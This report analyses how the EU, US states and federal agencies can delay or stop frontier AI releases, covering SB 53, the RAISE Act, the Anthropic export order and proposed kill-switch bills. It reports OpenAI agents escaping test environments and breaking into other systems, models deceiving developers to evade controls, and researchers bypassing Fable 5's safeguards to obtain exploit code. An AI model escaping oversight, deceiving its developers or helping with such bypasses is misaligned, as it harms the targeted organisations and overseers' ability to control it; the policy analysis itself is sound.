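Nearly all the leading developers are American, so enforcement is also a diplomatic matter. The new powers could worsen already tense relations with the United States, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission is also seeking a global agreement on AI, which needs American support, but it has so far failed to win over President Trump. It therefore has reasons to avoid a public fight with OpenAI or Anthropic, though no public evidence shows that it has held back an order because of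 them. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under a different law, on competition in digital markets, which shows that it is willing to penalise a large American company. But that fine punished past conduct. An order to keep a new model off the market would have to come within weeks, on the basis of a disputed test, and could deprive European businesses of a product that their competitors elsewhere were already using.

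## What US state laws require before release

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's rules for general-purpose models, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as following the same core template. They rely mainly on a document in which the developer sets its own safety rules, and none of them creates an authority that can test a model and request changes, as the EU's AI Office can.

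### A safety framework that the developer writes

California's SB 53, the first of the three, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including the level of ability at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and its use of outside testers. The company must also explain how it reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally. The law does not set the danger level or specify how well the safeguards must work.

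California can penalise a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report a serious incident, misleads the public about its risks or its compliance, or breaks its own framework. A company that releases a model above its own risk threshold now breaks the law in California, whereas under the Seoul commitments it broke only a promise. The attorney general has to prove only that the company did not do what its framework said it would, not that the model was dangerous or that anyone was hurt.

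The framework has to deal with "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. The developer's model must be capable of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
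- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

### The three laws compared

All three laws apply to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliated companies. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but the main penalty clauses mention only large developers.

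The table draws on the text of California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The start date for California comes from the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
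|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds |
| What a large developer needs before release | A published framework, and a transparency report by the day of release | The same, with the framework "in detail", plus a disclosure statement | The same as California, plus a disclosure statement; framework only from 2028 |
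| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for disclosure statements | Attorney general; the agency for disclosure statements |
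| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The transparency report is the main document tied to a particular release. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can publish the report when it releases the model to customers, and no official has to read it first. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

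Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. In California the developer can choose a different reasonable schedule, while in New York the new office must agree to any change.

The rules on incidents leave out many failures. Loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack, unless the agents' behaviour met the criteria for deception.

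The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of the company's own framework. The governor signed the bill that December after negotiating changes, and signed the changes in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the changes replaced much of the bill's text with language from California's law. They also removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and created an office that can write rules, including rules that require developers to report or publish more than the Act requires.

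### The test case in California

Suppose the developer in the test case is large enough for SB 53 to apply in full. In its framework, it might commit not to release a model with advanced hacking abilities until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying to get past the safeguards without obtaining working help with an attack. If the institute's testers obtained such help in 20 hours, releasing the model on schedule would violate the framework, and the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million.

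The framework might instead require senior managers to consider the results of outside tests and apply the safeguards they judge appropriate. The managers could then discuss the institute's finding, decide that the remaining risk was acceptable and release the model, and they would have complied with the framework. Only the first developer would have broken the law, even though the institute's finding and the danger to the public are the same in both cases.

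The first developer could also avoid its commitment by changing its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could drop the 200-hour test the day before the release and tell the public almost a month afterwards. The attorney general might argue that the old framework, still on the company's website, had become a misleading statement about its safety practices. This argument is reasonable, but it would be easier to make if the law required the company to publish a change before relying on it.

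SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk seems to exclude a cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model at each step, because the attack has human oversight. An attack by an agent that a criminal starts and leaves to work alone fits the definition much better, provided the possible damage is large enough. A developer whose framework promised strong safeguards against all hacking could therefore argue that SB 53 enforces the promise only for the second kind of attack.

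The attorney general may not learn of the dispute in time. The developer does not have to send the state the institute's finding, and its transparency report is not due until release. An employee who assesses such risks could warn the attorney general earlier. SB 53 forbids the developer to punish the employee for doing so if the employee reasonably believes that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. In the test case, such a warning may be the state's best chance of finding out within the 28 days.

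### None of these laws lets an official block an unsafe release

No official in California, New York or Illinois can use these laws to block a model's release on safety grounds. The attorneys general can seek penalties after a violation, and the agencies that receive reports can read them and pass them on. Proposals that California's governor published in November 2026 include a power to order an emergency shutdown, but this is not yet law.

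New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement works more like a company register than a licence. The developer gives its name, addresses, main owners and contact people, and pays a share of the cost of running the scheme. Neither law gives the agency power to refuse the statement because it doubts the model's safeguards. A developer that files nothing faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day.

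A California court might be able to block a release, which state officials cannot do themselves. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices, which courts generally take to include breaches of other statutes, and the attorney general can ask a judge for an injunction under it. SB 53 says that it does not limit remedies under existing law. If a planned release would break the developer's own framework, the attorney general could argue that the release was an unlawful practice and ask the judge to stop it. The developer would probably answer that the legislature chose a capped penalty for such breaches. Even if the judge agreed with the attorney general, the argument would not work against a developer whose framework promised very little. The law could also change, because SB 53 gives way to federal law and some bills in Congress would override state rules.

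### Independent verifiers and auditors

Each year from 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor, who can find breaches that the state would miss. No other state required this when the law passed, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

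Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from disclosure to independent verification. The auditor verifies whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework, but does not have to decide whether a model is safe to release. A developer that promised only to consider test results could therefore receive a clean report. Because the audit is annual, it could also come months after a model's release.

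California passed two laws on outside assessment of AI in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems and models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. In July, SB 813 was still a bill about a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the subject line of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The title of the enacted version, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), mentions only verification organisations.

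These laws could make outside assessments more trustworthy, but they do not appear to require a frontier developer to get one before release. The governor ordered state agencies to implement both quickly, and the experts he had appointed then recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. They also want the state to license verifiers and to consider assigning them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers that give them work, CalMatters reported. A register does not remove that pressure if developers still choose their own assessors.

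### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first lawsuit by a state over the attacks. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which concerns harm to a whole community or a large number of people. It does not cite SB 53.

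The first claim is partly about deception. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, but it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and broke its own internal policies. The state also alleges that letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission was an unlawful or unfair practice, an allegation that does not depend on what OpenAI had promised.

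In its nuisance claim, California argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains. If a court agreed, it could order changes to how OpenAI develops models long before their release. The same theory would be harder to apply to the test case, because the harm would come from criminals using the model, not from the developer's own agents. But California's courts have allowed nuisance claims against manufacturers before. In 2017 an appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger.

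California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money, give up any profits from the violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count differently, such as by treating each misleading statement as a violation, but the orders and the claim on profits are likely to matter more to OpenAI.

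OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have reported break-ins by their own systems. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. Other companies' failures do not answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions, but they may help the company argue that its testing was no worse than normal industry practice.

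The case is at an early stage. On 17 November no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI has disclosed. The state says OpenAI had made public only 27 of the roughly 80 incidents. The attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, and the complaint says the company responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. SB 53 had been in force for nine months at the time of the subpoena, but it requires reports of lost control only in limited circumstances, so OpenAI may not have had to report most of these incidents to the state.

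### Does disclosure lead to enforcement or to vague promises?

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters see the law as a critical first step towards transparency. A state that has never regulated frontier developers does not know which tests work or how much risk each company accepts. Published frameworks let officials compare companies, and incident reports show where the frameworks fail. Legislators can then use this evidence to write stricter rules. Within a year of SB 53's signing, New York set a shorter reporting deadline and Illinois added audits, which gives this argument some support.

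Disclosure can also help the state in court. A company that has publicly described its safeguards cannot easily claim later that nobody expected them, and if the description was false, the attorney general can sue without proving injury. The complaint against OpenAI relies heavily on the company's own statements and reports. OpenAI published many of these voluntarily, however, so the lawsuit is better evidence that disclosure helps than that SB 53 does.

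The objection is that these laws penalise companies for being precise. A company can be fined if it promises a specific test and fails it, but a promise to use its judgement is almost impossible to break. Its lawyers will therefore want to replace "we will not release" with "we will consider", and they can do so in the yearly review the law requires. New York requires a framework "in detail", which gives the attorney general some grounds to challenge an empty one. But a company can describe at length how its managers reach a decision without committing them to any particular result.

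Companies do have reasons to make firm promises. Business customers may prefer a developer with clear rules, safety staff may insist on them, and journalists will notice if a company weakens its framework. This pressure is weakest just before an important launch, when keeping the promise would hurt the company most. So the objection seems right about the test case, even if disclosure improves safety practices over several years.

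A minimum standard set by the state would deal with much of the problem, because a company could not avoid it by promising less. In November 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, the governor's experts recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. California's legislators can introduce bills on these proposals from 7 December.

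## US federal powers borrowed from other purposes

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law to take two advanced models off the market within hours. Officials in California, New York and Illinois could not have done the same under their states' AI laws. Congress wrote export control law to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign adversaries, but the department relied on it because no federal statute lets an official stop a release because a model is unsafe. Federal officials could use several other powers in a similar way, though most suit the purpose less well.

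### How the Commerce Department shut down two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, AISI and several private groups had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

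Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of them. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told federal officials about the research (Gizmodo, *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*). Federal officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Up to this point the episode resembled the test case, except that the model was already on the market.

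At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required the company to get a government licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) gives the deadline as 90 minutes. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it cut off access for everyone.

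The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the department can send without public rule-making first to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that officials had often sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, but never one this broad. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, and a statutory provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology. But the letter covered foreign nationals from every country, and the department did not explain which military-intelligence uses it feared.

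Anthropic says it received only an oral account of the concern. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in its own tests, every model could produce the same exploit code, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated, but the government has not published the evidence that would settle the matter.

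On 26 June the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. In the letter allowing this, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), officials wrote of "diversion risks", the export-control term for technology reaching the wrong hands. By the end of the month Anthropic had trained a new automated filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the case for the original order is weaker.

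Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access on 1 July. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

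### Does using a model count as an export?

Export law fits a developer that sends a controlled model's parameters abroad. It fits much less well when a customer abroad queries the model through a website, because the parameters stay on the developer's servers. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that answering a customer's question releases no controlled technology, since the customer never sees the parameters or the source code. The Commerce bureau that runs the controls wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

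The government has two possible replies. One is that a foreign rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The other, suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), is that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. This second argument could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the developer's filters did not work, which was in dispute.

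Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face. But in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. The department also had no easier option, because in 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a rule that put model parameters on the list of controlled items.

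No court has decided whether the department exceeded its powers. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane's lawyers represented Legion and also wrote the firm's analysis of the settlement. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. A lawsuit would have been difficult because Congress exempted export control decisions from most ordinary review of agency action, but a challenger can still argue that officials went beyond the statute or breached the Constitution.

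Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether his department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether officials had tested other developers' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the licence requirement lifted.

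### The Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make a company accept national defence contracts and perform them before its other business. The president can also direct how the company allocates materials, services and facilities for national defence. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an order about cyberattacks could fall within it. Presidents have delegated most of these decisions to department heads.

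The Defense Production Act is better suited to forcing a company to supply something than to making it withhold something. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic provide its Claude models without the company's restrictions. To control distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met. Copies of a model are not scarce, though the computers that run it may be, so an order to delay a release would be hard to justify.

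The Act also includes a power to require information, which would be more useful in the test case. In October 2023 President Biden used it in an order requiring developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A new order could require developers to report test results before a release, but officials would need powers under another law to act on them. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

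The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, and then block or regulate transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury usually administers the resulting sanctions and has used them to restrict some cloud services to Russia. An order could in principle stop an American developer from selling access to foreign customers, but it would not cover sales to Americans.

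This Act also bars the president from restricting "informational materials", to protect the free flow of publications and ideas. Federal judges relied on this limit in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok, and a developer would argue that a model's answers deserve the same protection. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not authorise the president's tariffs. Courts may defer to a president on whether an emergency exists, but they still enforce the limits on his response.

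| Power | Legal trigger | Who decides | Speed | Sanction | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | For the June letter, military-intelligence use or an emerging technology essential to national security | Commerce Department | Same day | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison; civil penalty of $300,000 or twice the transaction's value | Narrow: mainly the Constitution and the limits of the statute |
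| Defense Production Act | Need to promote national defence; further findings to control the civilian market | President or a department head | Usually days | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison | Available, with deference on defence needs |
| Emergency economic powers | Declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad | President, then usually the Treasury | Same day | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison; civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the transaction's value | Available, with deference on whether there is an emergency |
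| Exclusion from purchasing under the 2018 supply-chain law | Significant supply-chain risk, with no less intrusive measure reasonably available | Head of the purchasing agency | About a month for a response; immediate if urgent | Loss of the agency's business, including through contractors | Direct challenge in a federal appeals court |

The prison terms apply to individuals who break the law wilfully, and agencies raise the civil penalties for inflation.

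### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The government can also use its position as a customer to put pressure on a developer. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. It later asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not think Claude was safe for either.

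On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. Formal determinations under two statutes followed on 3 March, though Anthropic did not receive one of them until 19 March, according to its court brief (Anthropic, 2026). The department then gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

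The two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently, and the courts reached opposite results. The older statute concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and in August a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a thin record, with the government's whole reasoning in a four-page memorandum. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company. The judge found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them and had denied it a chance to respond first.

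The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". The ban they upheld covers only Defense Department work.

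On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse thought a rehearing likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

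Under the majority's interpretation, following safety recommendations could count against a developer. A developer that strengthens its cyber safeguards on an institute's advice also trains its model to refuse certain tasks. An agency that wanted the model for offensive operations could treat those safeguards as a reason to exclude the supplier, although the department would still have to find a significant risk to national security.

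The Pentagon has a real interest in avoiding software that may refuse a lawful order during an operation, because an army cannot rely on it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised the California decision for giving this interest too little weight. The California judge agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier, but she objected to penalties that went far beyond that choice.

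An agency could use the same buying power to promote safety by refusing to buy a model until an institute was satisfied with its safeguards. The developer could still sell the model to everybody else. A $200 million contract is also small for a company that investors valued at $965 billion in 2026, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. A ban on all business with defence contractors would hurt much more, but the California judge found that Hegseth had no statutory authority for that part of his announcement.

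### The test case under an export order

Suppose the developer in the test case is American and CAISI made the finding. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so Lutnick could have the finding on the first day and send a letter that evening. He would not have to hold a hearing or wait for an appeal period to end. If the developer disobeyed, its managers would risk prison. None of the British or European powers could produce a binding order as quickly with so little preparation.

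The extra time before release could make the order less effective than it was in June. Anthropic shut out its American customers only because it had 90 minutes and no way to verify nationality. With 28 days, a developer might set up identity checks, at least for business customers, and release the model on schedule to US citizens and permanent residents. An American criminal could then use the model with its weak safeguards, and a Canadian hospital would be unable to use it to test its own defences.

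The order could also slow the repair, because many of the engineers who would strengthen the safeguards may be foreign nationals. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the parameters could lock out the people needed to fix the problem. The department could license these engineers individually or exempt them, as it did for Anthropic's foreign employees in the letter of 26 June (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*).

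The export-control power is most doubtful for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. The regulations exempt software that its owner has published for anyone to obtain, so a developer could argue that publishing the parameters takes the model outside the rules. The department would probably reply that it had imposed the licence requirement first.

CAISI's finding also concerns criminals, whereas the regulation cited in June concerns military intelligence. The department would have to show that hostile governments were likely to use the model for military intelligence, or rely on the provision for emerging technology and answer questions about the procedure it skipped. But the developer would need a judge to suspend the order within weeks. The June controls lasted 18 days without a ruling, so a legally weak order could easily outlast the four weeks that matter.

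### Speed without a safety standard

These laws allow officials to act quickly because they leave out much of what a safety law would contain, including definitions of an unsafe model and an adequate safeguard. After the June order, a developer still could not tell whether one narrow bypass was enough to get a model withdrawn. Anthropic argued that applying that standard would halt nearly all releases, since no developer can yet make a model impossible to trick.

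Anthropic has started drafting a way to rate bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs, and how easily others could find the technique. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. Officials might have disagreed, but both sides would at least have been arguing about the same questions. A public authority would have to write or approve the final version, because companies have an interest in setting a high threshold for intervention.

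Anthropic also had no formal chance to answer the evidence before the order. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that the letter lifting the order contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right of appeal. War on the Rocks, a national security website, published a proposal under which the government would bear the burden of proof, an independent body would validate the finding, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. Bills in Congress would create a dedicated power, but in June officials had only the export law.

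A power with so few conditions is easy to use for other purposes. The export order came while Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon, and Hegseth publicly celebrated it. EFF, a civil liberties group, argues that the government has repeatedly singled out one company. The evidence of an improper motive is much stronger for the supply-chain designation, where a judge examined the record and found retaliation. In June there was a genuine report from Amazon, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. It also persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so its concern extended beyond Anthropic. But the department never had to publish its reasons, and nobody outside the government can establish which motive mattered most.

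### The case for voluntary arrangements

On 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump had taken a different approach by signing Executive Order 14409, which gave security officials 60 days to develop the classified benchmark for its voluntary framework. It also set up a clearinghouse for companies and agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities.

CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary too, but after the June episode Anthropic promised the government more than before: earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a large amount of computing power for the testers' research. These promises could improve testing. They do not oblige the company to delay a release if the results are bad, although Lutnick's letter links the company's commitments to the threat of new export controls.

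In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the president to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible committee of the board. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". An auditor could tell a company's directors that managers had ignored a safety recommendation, but the accord gives no official the power to enforce it.

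The administration defends this approach mainly on economic grounds. The June executive order attributes rapid growth and investment in AI to removing bureaucratic constraints, and officials said the export rule rescinded in 2025 would have stifled innovation. A licensing system could delay harmless releases along with dangerous ones. It would also favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, and officials might struggle to keep its tests up to date.

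The Fable 5 case gives this argument some support. Government testers had examined the model before its launch, and the reported bypass emerged afterwards, so a licensing authority that relied on the same tests might well have approved the release. Sacks also describes compulsion as a last resort, which the government used only after a request to fix or withdraw the model had failed. On that view, most developers will cooperate most of the time, and the state needs force only in exceptional cases.

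But much of the cooperation after 12 June is poor evidence that voluntary arrangements work by themselves. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration had approved. He supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers" (Reuters, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). OpenAI had just seen Anthropic decline an informal request and lose its two most capable models, so it had good reason to treat the next request as mandatory.

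## Designing a power to delay or stop a release

After the June export order, members of Congress, Anthropic and a panel advising California's governor proposed dedicated powers to stop a dangerous model. None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026. Those that specify a level of danger use similar figures, but they differ on who decides and when a court gets involved.

The most detailed of these is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

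### What the drafter has to decide

An official can issue an order within hours, but may have political reasons for acting or for doing nothing. A judge is more independent, but must wait for someone to bring a case and depends on expert witnesses for the technical facts. The FRONTIER Act would give the decision to the Commerce Secretary, who would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Under Secretary would also license outside evaluators and receive companies' safety reports. Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

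The drafter must also set the level of risk that triggers the power. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning that the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. California's SB 53 uses the same figures but seems to leave out a cyberattack that a criminal directs step by step. The FRONTIER Act includes help with a "cyber weapon", which it does not define, if that help is not publicly available. The model in the test case could therefore meet the federal threshold if officials could show that an attack might cause harm on that scale.

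The evidence needed to justify a delay should depend on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a four-week delay would cost the developer and its customers $200 million, and the feared attack would do $2 billion of damage. The delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the attack by more than 10 percentage points. If the attack would do $20 billion of damage, the threshold falls to one percentage point. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well for a new model, so the bill sets its standard in words. The Secretary needs only a "preliminary determination" to issue a provisional order, but must make a written finding that states its factual basis before issuing a final one.

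A short order limits the harm from a mistake but may end before the developer has fixed the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding each time. Every order must state what would end it.

A law can let a court review the evidence before an order takes effect, soon afterwards, or only when most of the delay is over. The FRONTIER Act gives the developer an early hearing, but within the Commerce Department rather than in court. The developer can challenge an order in court only once it is final, unless it argues that the law itself is unconstitutional.

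Finally, the evaluator may miss its deadline. Another bill would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to a model. If the board received the model in the test case on the day of the institute's finding, its 45 days would end 17 days after the planned release. Allowing release before the evaluation was finished would reward a developer for slowing the evaluators down, while holding the model back until then would let an understaffed office block a company by doing nothing.

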